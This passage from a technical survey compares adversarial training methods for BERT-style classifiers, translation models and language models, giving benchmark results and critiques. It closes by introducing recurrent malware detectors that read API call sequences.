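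FreeLB raised BERT-base's average score on the hidden test sets from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8 with an ensemble of seven models per task. SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy on the development sets from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE and from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI. These were among the best results of late 2019 and are now useful mainly as controlled comparisons.

Jiang and colleagues also removed each penalty in turn from BERT-base. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

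| Penalties | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 91.1 | 63.5 |
| Limit on updates only | 84.8 | 91.3 | 70.8 |
| Adversarial only | 85.4 | 91.6 | 71.2 |
| Both | 85.6 | 91.7 | 71.2 |

On RTE, the limit on updates alone gave 7.3 of the 7.7-point gain, with no adversarial training. Either penalty apparently helped on this small dataset mostly by reducing overfitting. Training on several related tasks at once did better than either penalty, reaching 79.1%. The evidence for the adversarial penalty is stronger on MNLI, where it added 0.9 points by itself, compared with 0.3 from the limit on updates.

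### Gains that shrink or disappear

These averages are not enough to show that embedding perturbations always help text models. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues ran each RoBERTa model with five random seeds, so the gains over their own baseline runs can be compared with the variation between seeds. The gains on CoLA and STS-B are probably real. CoLA rose by 3.6 points, with standard deviations of 1.3 for ordinary training and 0.9 for FreeLB, and STS-B rose by 0.5 points, with deviations of 0.2 or less. Chance could account for the gains on SST-2 (0.2 points, with deviations of 0.3 and 0.2) and MRPC (0.7 points, with deviations of 0.5 and 0.7). RTE is in between, with a gain of 2.5 points and deviations of 1.7 and 1.2.

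Other results are flat or negative. With BERT-base, FreeLB lowered test accuracy on MRPC from 84.8% to 83.5%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's development accuracy from 77.6% to 78.8%, but test accuracy with FreeLB was 72.2%, compared with a published 72.1% for ordinary RoBERTa.

Adversarial training also helps less when there is more fine-tuning data. Jiang and colleagues added SMART to a model already trained on several tasks, then trained it on different amounts of the inference dataset SNLI. SMART raised accuracy from 85.2% to 86.0% with about 5,500 examples, but only from 91.5% to 91.6% with all 549,000.

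The usual explanation for the gains is that adversarial training makes a model's loss change less around each training text, and that this helps the model generalise. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tested the first claim by searching for the largest rise in loss within a small region around each development text. FreeLB models had the smallest median rise on RTE, CoLA and MRPC, which supports it. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. On MRPC, the FreeLB model's median rise was about a third of the ordinary model's, yet in this comparison it was less accurate (91.2% against 91.7%). On CoLA, the PGD model's loss could rise about twenty times as much as the ordinary model's, yet it scored higher.

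### Longer perturbations and replaced words

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues aimed to improve generalisation, but they also describe their adversary as strictly stronger than one restricted to text, since it can change embeddings in ways that no real word would. This is true only if the radius is large enough to reach the vectors of other words. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *Searching for an Effective Defender* that the commonly used radius was far too small for this.

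One study fine-tuned BERT with eleven defences and attacked the resulting models under the same limits. An attacker could choose from at most 50 replacements per word and change up to 30% of the words in an AG's News article or 10% in an IMDB review. Defenders had no access to the attacker's synonym list. FreeLB++, the study's variant of FreeLB, removes the limit on the perturbation's norm and takes 30 steps on AG's News and 10 on IMDB. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean text and under two attacks, one of which, BERT-Attack, uses BERT to generate the replacements.

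| Training | AG's News, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| On searched word replacements | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

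Letting a defense use the attacker's synonym list can raise its measured robustness considerably. The method of Dong and colleagues, which perturbs words only within the region spanned by their synonyms, kept 28.2% accuracy under TextFooler on AG's News without the attacker's list and 39.0% when Li and colleagues supplied it. Perturbations that use no list can't lose robustness from a mismatch with the attacker's list.

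Dropping the limit does not make the perturbation infinitely long. Each step adds at most $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps

$$\lVert\delta_t\rVert \le \lVert\delta_0\rVert + t\alpha$$

and the number of steps sets the reach. Li and colleagues also varied the limit on AG's News:

| Limit on length | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
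|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1, or none | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

PGD gained as much from larger perturbations as FreeLB did, so the protection against TextFooler does not come from FreeLB's averaging of gradients. The benefit also depends on the attack. Against BERT-Attack, FreeLB was no more robust with no limit on perturbation size than with the smallest limit. FreeLB's clean accuracy was also half a point lower with no limit than with the smallest, although Li and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy rises with the limit.

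When they varied the number of steps without limiting the perturbation size, clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both methods. Accuracy under attack peaked at ten steps for PGD and thirty for FreeLB, then declined. They suggest that too few steps may explore too little of the space around a text, while too many may produce points too unlike any real text to be useful. Because more steps also allowed larger perturbations, the experiment doesn't show whether extra steps would help if the perturbation size were capped.

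### Stopping near the decision boundary

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, proposed a more specific reason for the decline. A moderate number of steps moves a perturbed text close to the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes, and training on such texts makes the boundary more robust. Further steps move the text far past the boundary, and training on it interferes with learning from ordinary texts.

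Zhu, Gu and colleagues tested the idea with a toy experiment on SST-2. They used a word-replacement attack to alter the training sentences until a base model misclassified them. A new model trained only on these sentences, with their original labels, learned to classify nearly all of them correctly but got only about 15% of normal test sentences right. They then undid the last replacement in each sentence, so that the base model classified it correctly again. A model trained on these "friendly" sentences scored about 93% on the test set, the same as one trained on the originals.

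A single word per sentence made a difference of almost 80 points. The first model's 15% accuracy was well below the 50% expected from guessing on a two-class task, so it had learned something close to the reverse of the right rule. This is unsurprising, because the base model had misclassified every sentence in the training set, so the features it associated with praise now mostly came with the label "negative". Practical adversarial training also includes the original texts, which makes the harm far smaller. A model trained on a mixture of original and misclassified sentences had 92.2% clean accuracy, compared with 92.4% for ordinary training.

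Geometry-aware training, or GAT, generates the friendly texts once, before the main training. It then computes embedding perturbations for the original and friendly texts, and trains on the originals and both perturbed sets. The friendly texts already lie near the boundary, so the embedding search should need fewer steps. The next table gives BERT-base's clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, in per cent. BAE is another attack that draws replacements from BERT.

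| Training | Inner steps | SST-2, clean | TextFooler | BAE | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 92.4 | 32.8 | 39.8 | 91.2 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 10 | 93.3 | 41.9 | 44.2 | 92.1 | 39.5 | 41.2 |
| FreeLB++ | 30 | 93.4 | 45.6 | 42.9 | 92.3 | 49.8 | 48.3 |
| FreeLB++ | 50 | 92.0 | 45.5 | 44.6 | 92.3 | 50.2 | 48.2 |
| GAT | 1 | 92.8 | 45.8 | 45.5 | 91.8 | 58.3 | 54.6 |
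| GAT | 10 | 93.2 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 92.0 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| GAT | 30 | 92.7 | 52.5 | 46.1 | 92.4 | 59.0 | 54.4 |

The evidence that too many steps hurt clean accuracy is weak. Between 30 and 50 steps, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on SST-2, or about 12 of 872 sentences, and didn't fall on IMDB. The table better supports a more modest conclusion, that going from 30 to 50 steps adds almost no robustness.

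The advantage of unlimited perturbations did not fully carry over to SST-2 either. FreeLB with its usual limit kept 42.7% accuracy under TextFooler and 46.7% under BAE, about as good as FreeLB++ at any number of steps. The advantage was clear on IMDB, where the limited version kept only 34.6% under TextFooler.

GAT with one perturbation step matched or beat FreeLB++ with 50 steps on both datasets. On IMDB it also beat GAT with ten steps by almost eight points, a result Zhu, Gu and colleagues don't explain. Part of GAT's gain comes from the friendly texts themselves. Under TextBugger, an attack that changes both words and characters, ordinary training on SST-2 kept 38.5% accuracy. Adding friendly texts raised this to 44.4% without embedding perturbations, 49.0% with one perturbation step and 53.8% with 30. One step on the original texts alone reached only 39.6%.

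Switching to a better encoder can improve robustness as much as adversarial training does. DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, had 53.7% accuracy under TextFooler attack on SST-2 after ordinary fine-tuning, slightly more than BERT trained with GAT and 30 steps. GAT raised DeBERTa's accuracy under attack to 60.4% without lowering its clean accuracy.

### Three families of training on one model

So far the comparisons have mostly been between methods of the same kind. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared three families on BERT sentiment classifiers:

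- **Augmentation before fine-tuning** adds altered texts that no attack has selected. They come from back-translation or from SSMBA, which masks words and fills the gaps with a language model's predictions.
- **Input-space training** searches for damaging word replacements during training, with A2T, A2T-MLM or BERT-Attack.
- **Embedding-space training** takes three gradient steps. One version trains on the perturbed point with the correct label, as PGD does. The other, which they call LDS, penalises the change in the model's prediction, like the first penalty in SMART.

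The models were trained on Rotten Tomatoes (RT) or IMDB, tested on the same dataset and on Yelp reviews, and subjected to four word-replacement attacks. The table gives the average attack success rate (lower is better), clean accuracy in per cent, and training time on IMDB relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training | Attack success, RT | Attack success, IMDB | RT | RT to Yelp | IMDB | IMDB to Yelp | Time |
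|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 63.8 | 85.27 | 87.06 | 93.49 | 91.24 | 1.0 |
| SSMBA | 60.3 | 61.0 | 85.24 | 87.72 | 93.49 | 91.17 | 1.4 |
| Back-translation | 56.5 | 41.6 | 84.96 | 87.77 | 93.44 | 91.50 | 2.7 |
| A2T | 56.1 | 59.5 | 83.58 | 83.62 | 92.59 | 89.97 | 20.3 |
| A2T-MLM | 57.2 | 49.2 | 83.90 | 81.79 | 92.70 | 89.15 | 18.9 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.1 | 52.6 | 84.61 | 80.41 | 92.63 | 90.04 | 18.9 |
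| PGD | 60.5 | 66.2 | 86.59 | 88.16 | 93.80 | 92.11 | 2.0 |
| LDS | 61.5 | 71.4 | 86.49 | 81.80 | 93.24 | 92.09 | 2.1 |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that augmentation and input-space training give more robustness and embedding-space training gives better generalisation, but both advantages depend on the method. Among the augmentation methods, only back-translation gave much protection. On IMDB it did better than every search-based method, in about a seventh of the time. PGD raised clean accuracy in all four columns, by 0.3 to 1.3 points, but LDS lost over five points on Yelp after training on Rotten Tomatoes.

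Input-space training lowered clean accuracy in every case. Altinisik and colleagues attribute this to replacements that change a text's meaning but leave its label the same. However, Yoo and Qi had found small gains within each dataset when they trained BERT sentiment classifiers with A2T, so the effect on clean accuracy seems to depend on details of the set-up.

Altinisik and colleagues found that embedding-space training made a model easier to attack on IMDB. TextFooler succeeded against their PGD model 94.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the ordinarily trained model. Li and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset. The perturbation radius is a likely reason for the difference. Altinisik and colleagues limited perturbations to a length of 0.003, less than a third of the smallest limit in the AG's News experiment, where PGD was barely more robust than ordinary training. Their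 results are good evidence about very small perturbations, but not about the long ones in FreeLB++.

They also compared PGD and LDS on the simplest possible model, a line $y=\theta x$ with one parameter. For a fixed perturbation $\delta$, the smoothness penalty in LDS leads to

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i (x_i^2+\delta^2)}$$

This is the ordinary least-squares estimate with an extra term in the denominator, which pulls $\theta$ towards zero. Across 25 training runs of a single neuron, PGD's estimates varied less, but LDS's were closer to the true value when the data were noisy. These results suggested that PGD would be more robust and that LDS would generalise at least as well as PGD. In BERT, PGD did better on both robustness and generalisation.

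### What the neuron analysis supports

Altinisik and colleagues suggest that embedding perturbations improved accuracy by producing more specialised neurons, each tied to a particular linguistic property, so that the model learns the task instead of memorising examples. To test this, they fine-tuned new BERT models to tag parts of speech, because sentiment labels don't apply to single words. For each part of speech, they picked the five neurons most associated with it, listed the words that activated those neurons most, and counted how many of the words belonged to that part of speech.

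| Part of speech | Ordinary | LDS | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 2 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 6 of 10 |
| Comparative adjective | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 13 |
| Modal verb | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Past-tense verb | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Colon or semicolon | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Third-person present verb | 4 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 10 |
| Adverb | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Verb in "-ing" | 10 of 12 | 14 of 18 | 15 of 15 |

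Overall, 46% of the words matched for the ordinary model, 53% for LDS and 66% for PGD, which fits the explanation. But the counts are tiny, and the match for past-tense verbs fell from 100% to 0% under both adversarial methods. In a second test, which used only the ten top-ranked neurons to predict the tags, the ordinary model scored 34.2%, PGD 35.3% and LDS 38.6%. If specialised neurons caused the better generalisation, PGD should have beaten LDS, because it was the more accurate sentiment classifier, but it scored only 1.1 points above the ordinary model. The neurons also come from part-of-speech taggers, so the analysis provides little direct evidence about why sentiment accuracy rose.

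*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) argues that a perturbation improves the model only if it shifts the representation that the encoder builds from the whole text (its output vectors), and that raising the final loss is not enough. This would explain why perturbations that all raise the loss can differ in their benefit. Its method, CreAT, chooses perturbations for their effect on the encoder's representation, and it achieved leading results on several benchmarks at the time.

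### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) retested PGD, FreeLB and a related method on six datasets. On a version of SST-2 with only 6,920 training sentences, PGD's accuracy results were modest.

| Model | Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 91.54 | 6.59 | 28.08 |
| BERT | PGD | 92.64 | 8.73 | 34.27 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 93.79 | 7.80 | 31.52 |
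| RoBERTa | PGD | 94.29 | 8.79 | 34.21 |
| DeBERTa | Ordinary | 95.22 | 8.57 | 39.65 |
| DeBERTa | PGD | 94.67 | 8.73 | 38.88 |

Clean accuracy improved less for RoBERTa than for BERT, and it fell for DeBERTa, though by only ten sentences out of 1,821. Robustness to TextFooler hardly changed. PGD took five steps of 0.03 from an initial perturbation of about 0.05, so the perturbation could reach at most about 0.2, well below the nominal limit of 1. The attacks ran at their default settings, without the cap on changed words that Li and colleagues imposed, which probably explains some of the low robustness figures.

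Wang and Lin found that softening the model's confidence during training gave more robustness than embedding perturbations, without an inner search for perturbations. One such method divides the model's scores by a temperature of 10 before computing the loss. Another, label smoothing, moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. The comparison somewhat favours label smoothing, because they tried five values of its main setting but left the embedding methods at a library's default settings.

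More recently, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) combined embedding perturbations with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of parameters and leaves the rest of the model fixed. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, they tested this on small datasets and noisy text and report much larger gains than for full fine-tuning under the same conditions. This agrees with the GLUE pattern of larger gains on small datasets.

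Cohen and colleagues attribute this to noisy sentences falling inside the perturbed region around the clean ones. They illustrate it with two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, but points that are close together in such a plot can be far apart in the full space. They consider this region inadequate for spelling errors that break a word into unfamiliar tokens, and for those they train on character edits found by search instead.

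According to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), nobody had yet studied PGD training as a defence for dense retrievers, which find documents by comparing vectors, or for the rerankers that sort the results.

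## Translation and language modelling

A classifier gives one answer per text, but a translation model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An encoder turns the source sentence $x$ into vectors, from which a decoder computes the probability of a translation $y$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

During training, the decoder receives the correct earlier words $y_{<t}$, but at inference it receives its own output, so one wrong word caused by an altered source sentence may lead to others. Alterations are also more likely to change the correct output in translation than in classification. For example, replacing "he" with "she" doesn't change the sentiment of a positive review, but it requires a different translation.

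The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, which compares the output with a human translation, the reference:

$$\text{BLEU}=100\cdot\min\big(1,e^{1-r/c}\big)\cdot(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs in the output that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. The exponential factor lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Suppose the reference is "the film was surprisingly good" and the output is "the movie was surprisingly good". Four of the output's five words match, but neither of its four-word runs does, so this sentence alone would score zero despite being a good translation. BLEU therefore pools the counts over a whole test set, but it still penalises synonyms.

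### Training on misspelled text

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, translated misspelled French, German and Czech talks into English. They swapped adjacent letters, scrambled all the letters in a word, or replaced one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard. They also collected real errors from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, enough to misspell 40 to 51% of the words in the test texts. Keyboard typos lowered one German system's BLEU from 34.2 to 0.6. Real errors lowered Google Translate's BLEU on French from 43.3 to 16.7, and correcting the text first with a spell checker raised it only to 21.4.

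They then took a model that builds each word's vector from its characters and trained it on misspelled copies of the training data. They call this adversarial training, but they chose the errors at random and in advance, without using the model's loss. The table gives BLEU scores for French.

| Errors in training | Clean text | Swapped letters | Scrambled words | Keyboard typos | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
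| None | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swapped letters | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Scrambled words | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Real errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambled words and typos | 39.2 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| Scrambled words, typos and real errors | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Robustness to scrambled words transferred to swapped letters, a mild form of scrambling, but not vice versa. Robustness did not transfer usefully between scrambling, typos and real errors, so a model had to train on each kind of error to handle it. Training on all three lowered scores on clean text by 5.6 points.

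Training on real errors alone lowered the score by almost 14 points. One likely reason is that Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word for which their list had an error, so the model never saw those words spelled correctly. The test errors came from the same list, so some of the 36.0 may reflect memorised misspellings.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), training on a mixture of four kinds of synthetic errors regained 20% of the BLEU lost to real errors in Czech and 50% in German, and changed BLEU on clean text by less than a point. Belinkov and Bisk's mixture of scrambling and typos had regained only about 8% in German. The choice of synthetic errors probably explains part of the difference. Belinkov and Bisk inspected about 40 real German errors and found that 34% were phonetic misspellings and 32% were missing letters, neither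 of which were among their synthetic errors. But the four-part mixture had no significant effect on MTNT, a benchmark of noisy text from the internet.

Larger models need this training less. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, swapped letters in a growing share of English words and translated the text into French. They measured quality with COMET, a learned score, and estimated how many points each model would lose if every word contained a swap. A conventional model that handles only English to French would lose 71.0 points, compared with 21.8 for the multilingual model NLLB, 18.7 for the language model Tower and 4.5 for GPT-3.5. On clean text, all four scored within about a point of each other.

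Neither NLLB nor Tower used training designed for robustness. Size can't be the only reason they handled the errors well, because a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters did nearly as badly as the conventional model, while a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB did almost as well as the 3.3-billion-parameter version. The errors were random, so the results don't show how the models would fare against a search for the most damaging errors.

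### Altering the source and the decoder input

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, used the model's gradient to choose word replacements. They picked a quarter of the source positions at random. For each one, a language model that reads the words on both sides listed the ten most probable words, which form the candidate set $V_i$. From these they took the word whose embedding lies most nearly in the direction that raises the loss:

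$$x_i'=\arg\max_{v\in V_i}\cos\big(e(v)-e(x_i),\,g_i\big),\qquad g_i=\nabla_{e(x_i)}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]$$

With the candidate list, the search takes little compute and the sentence stays fluent. All replacements use the same gradient, so generating the altered sentences adds at most 20% to training time.

They then replaced half the words in the decoder's input, which in training is the correct translation shifted by one position. They chose replacements by the same rule, scoring candidates with both a language model and the translation model. They favoured positions where the model's attention weights on altered source words were high. The decoder still had to predict the correct translation, so it learned to continue correctly after a wrong word.

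The next table gives BLEU scores for Chinese-to-English translation on the validation set. For the noisy versions, Cheng and colleagues made 100 variants of each sentence by replacing some words at random with similar ones, then kept the variant that a language model scored as most fluent.

| Training | Clean | 5% of words replaced | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 44.59 | 41.54 | 38.84 | 35.71 |
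| Embedding perturbation (Miyato and colleagues' method) | 45.11 | 42.11 | 39.39 | 36.44 |
| Altered source and decoder input | 46.95 | 44.20 | 41.71 | 39.89 |

At 15% noise, the new method scored 4.2 points higher than ordinary training, but it was already 2.4 points ahead on clean text. Noise lowered its score by 7.1 points, compared with 8.9 for ordinary training, so the gain in robustness itself was 1.8 points. The noise was not chosen to hurt the model, so these scores don't measure adversarial accuracy. On clean English-to-German text, the method raised BLEU from 27.30 to 28.34 for a base-size transformer and from 28.40 to 30.01 for a larger one.

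Most of the gain on clean text came from altering the decoder input. Training the language models alongside the translator, without altering any sentences, gave 45.08. Altering only the source raised this to 45.23, altering only the decoder input to 46.26, and altering both to 46.95. SwitchOut, an earlier method that replaces random words in both source and target, gave 45.47, so choosing the words carefully seems to matter.

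Replacing half of the source words and none of the decoder's gave 44.25, worse than ordinary training. This is probably because a word that fits the context often doesn't mean the same as the word it replaces, as in the sentiment experiments with masked language models. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the fragility of translation by changing "he" to "she" in a Chinese sentence. If their method made that replacement in training, the model would be trained to translate "she" as "he".

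### Discounting attacks that change the meaning

If an attack changes what the source sentence means, a good translation should change too, and a low score against the old reference doesn't show a fault in the model. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, therefore measure how much of the meaning survives on both sides. Let $\hat x$ be the altered source, $y_M$ and $\hat y_M$ the model's translations before and after the attack, and $s$ a similarity between 0 and 1. The attack's score is

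$$\mathcal S=s(x,\hat x)+\frac{s(y,y_M)-s(y,\hat y_M)}{s(y,y_M)}$$

with the second term set to zero if the translation gets no worse. An attack succeeds if $\mathcal S>1$, which means that it damages the translation proportionally more than it damages the source. An attack that halves the quality of the translation fails this test if it also leaves the source only 40% similar to the original.

They recommend chrF for $s$, which compares short runs of characters instead of whole words and gives more weight to covering the reference than to avoiding extra text. On French sentences, its correlation with human ratings of similarity was only moderate, at 0.59, but higher than BLEU's 0.42.

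They tested attacks that replace three words per sentence. The rule for choosing replacements resembles that of Cheng and colleagues but uses the dot product with the gradient instead of the cosine. The dot product estimates how much the loss will rise. The table shows the results for an LSTM translating French into English. Scores are multiplied by 100, so an attack needs a score above 100 to succeed.

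| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Damage to translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.3 | 25.6 | 99.9 |
| The ten nearest words in embedding space | 77.6 | 15.2 | 92.8 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 86.6 | 23.6 | 110.2 |

The unrestricted attack is the strongest when only the translation is judged, but it turned "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into "construisant faire cela ?" ("building do this?"), which has no correct translation. Only letter swaps passed the test consistently across languages and models. chrF may be biased towards them because most of the characters stay in place. On Czech and German, the nearest-word replacements scored as closer to the original on a measure that recognises synonyms.

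The distinction also matters for training. Michel and colleagues trained the French LSTM on a weighted sum of the losses on original and altered sentences, then attacked it by swapping letters.

| Training replacements | Weight on altered sentences | Clean BLEU | Damage from swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.28 | 23.6 |
| Any word | 0.5 | 35.25 | 24.9 |
| Any word | 1 | 33.96 | 25.7 |
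| Swapped letters | 0.5 | 35.63 | 16.1 |
| Swapped letters | 1 | 35.33 | 15.7 |

Training only on meaning-changing replacements lowered BLEU on clean text, and training on these replacements didn't make the model more robust to swapped letters. Training on swapped letters reduced the damage they caused by about a third without hurting translation of clean text. This model reads whole words and treats every misspelling as the same unknown word. It may have learned mainly to translate sentences with an unknown word in them, which would help less in a model that splits misspellings into pieces.

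### Recent work on generated text

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 train text translation models on alterations found by search. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, still uses the method of Cheng and colleagues as its translation example. The robustness of large pretrained models may have reduced the demand for such training, and Peters and Martins point out that special training costs more as models grow.

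The closest recent example, *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026), addresses speech translation with grammatical errors common among non-native speakers, such as "you bring us happy" for "you bring us happiness". A search tries different forms of each noun, verb and adjective and keeps those that most disrupt the translation. Producing altered speech for training takes a lot of resources, so CMRT first trains the model to represent a spoken word and its written form by similar vectors. It then replaces parts of a clean recording's representation with the vectors of the altered written words. Across four language pairs, this raised BLEU on altered speech by more than 3 points on average. CMRT nearly matched training on synthetic altered speech and did better on clean recordings.

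Other researchers perturb vectors inside the model. *AdvSumm* (2025) applies PGD to the encoder's output in a summarisation model to reduce bias, because a query-based word search would have to generate a whole summary for each query. *Where to Defend?* (2026) perturbs the embeddings, the encoder's output or both in a transformer that transmits text over a communication channel. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to write new sentences that are hard to translate. It estimates difficulty without a reference, which avoids scoring an altered sentence against a translation that no longer matches it.

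### Language models with perturbed output vectors

The standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 55 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 55 equally likely words, so lower perplexity is better.

Wang, Gong and Liu (2019), in *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*, perturbed the vectors that recurrent models use to score possible next words. If $h$ summarises the text so far and $w_j$ is the output vector of word $j$, the model gives the correct word $i$ the probability

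$$p_i=\frac{e^{w_i^\top h}}{e^{w_i^\top h}+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{w_j^\top h}}$$

Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to $w_i$ changes only that word's score, which becomes $w_i^\top h+\delta^\top h$. The probability falls whenever the score falls, so the worst perturbation is the one that minimises $\delta^\top h$. Among vectors of length at most $\epsilon$, that is the one pointing directly away from $h$:

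$$\delta^*=-\epsilon\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},\qquad \text{new score}=w_i^\top h-\epsilon\lVert h\rVert$$

This is the exact inner maximum, and computing it requires no extra pass through the network. Perturbations of the input embeddings have no such exact solution, because the whole recurrent network lies between the embeddings and the loss.

With the perturbation, the correct word $i$ must outscore the others by a margin. If it still scores higher than word $j$ after its score drops by $\epsilon\lVert h\rVert$, then $(w_i-w_j)^\top h>\epsilon\lVert h\rVert$, which is possible only if the two word vectors are more than $\epsilon$ apart. Wang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.5% of the length of $w_i$, so the model can't weaken the perturbation by lengthening its vectors. The guaranteed separation is tiny, but they found that the distances between neighbouring words grew during training.

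The method was tested on Penn Treebank, which has 923,000 training words, and WikiText-2, which has about two million. The baseline is AWD-LSTM, a heavily regularised three-layer LSTM. The other rows add improvements cumulatively, ending with dynamic evaluation, which keeps adapting the model to the text during the test. The figures are test perplexities.

| Model | Penn Treebank, ordinary | Penn Treebank, adversarial | WikiText-2, ordinary | WikiText-2, adversarial |
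|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 57.30 | 55.01 | 65.80 | 61.56 |
| + mixture of softmaxes | 54.44 | 52.87 | 61.45 | 59.62 |
| + partial shuffling of the training text | 53.92 | 52.20 | 59.98 | 58.95 |
| + dynamic evaluation | 47.49 | 46.01 | 39.03 | 38.07 |

The gain was consistent, though on WikiText-2 it shrank from 4.2 perplexity points to about 1 as the baseline improved. It persisted on the larger WikiText-103 (103 million words), where perplexity fell from 33.0 to 31.6 with a different recurrent model. Wang and colleagues also added a little random noise to the input embeddings to speed up training, and these comparisons don't separate the effect of the noise from that of the adversarial perturbation.

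As with the LSTM classifiers, the perturbation works as regularisation. The adversarially trained model fitted the training text less closely than the ordinary one but predicted new text better. The method also raised BLEU on clean English-to-German translation from 27.30 to 28.43 for the base-size transformer, with almost no extra computation. This was slightly more than Cheng and colleagues achieved by altering words, but their method did better on the larger transformer, scoring 30.01 compared with 29.52.

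These results don show how the models handle altered prompts. The perturbation is applied after the network has processed the text, so the input is always the original words, and Wang and colleagues tested the method only on ordinary text. Perplexity on ordinary and altered text can move in opposite directions. Steger and colleagues pretrained their small model on random token splits, which raised its perplexity on normally split text but lowered it from 475 to 30 on heavily re-split text.

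## Malware detectors that read call sequences and bytes

Malware detection has real adversaries. As *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) points out, the author of a malicious program already wants to avoid detection, and adversarial examples are one more way to do it. The altered program must still run and do its harm. Attackers also have no reason to make a harmless program look malicious, so they alter only malicious ones. If $P(x)$ is the set of working variants of a program $x$, the training objective becomes

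$$\min_\theta \sum_{x\ \text{malicious}} \max_{x'\in P(x)} L(\theta,x',1) \;+ \sum_{x\ \text{benign}} L(\theta,x,0)$$

Because adversarial training alters the malware but not the benign programs, a model can learn to treat traces of the alteration as a sign of malware. This shortcut works against the attack used in training, but probably not against one that leaves different traces.

### How a recurrent detector reads a program

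Programs open files, send data and so on by making API calls, which are requests to the operating system. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran each program for two minutes in an isolated environment and recorded its calls. Their detector distinguishes 314 types of call and splits the record into windows of 140 calls. An LSTM reads each window one call at a time and outputs the probability that the window is malicious. An LSTM can relate distant calls better than a convolutional network.

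The detector flags a whole program if it classifies any window as malicious. An attacker therefore has to get every window past the detector, and a single misclassified window in a harmless program causes a false alarm.

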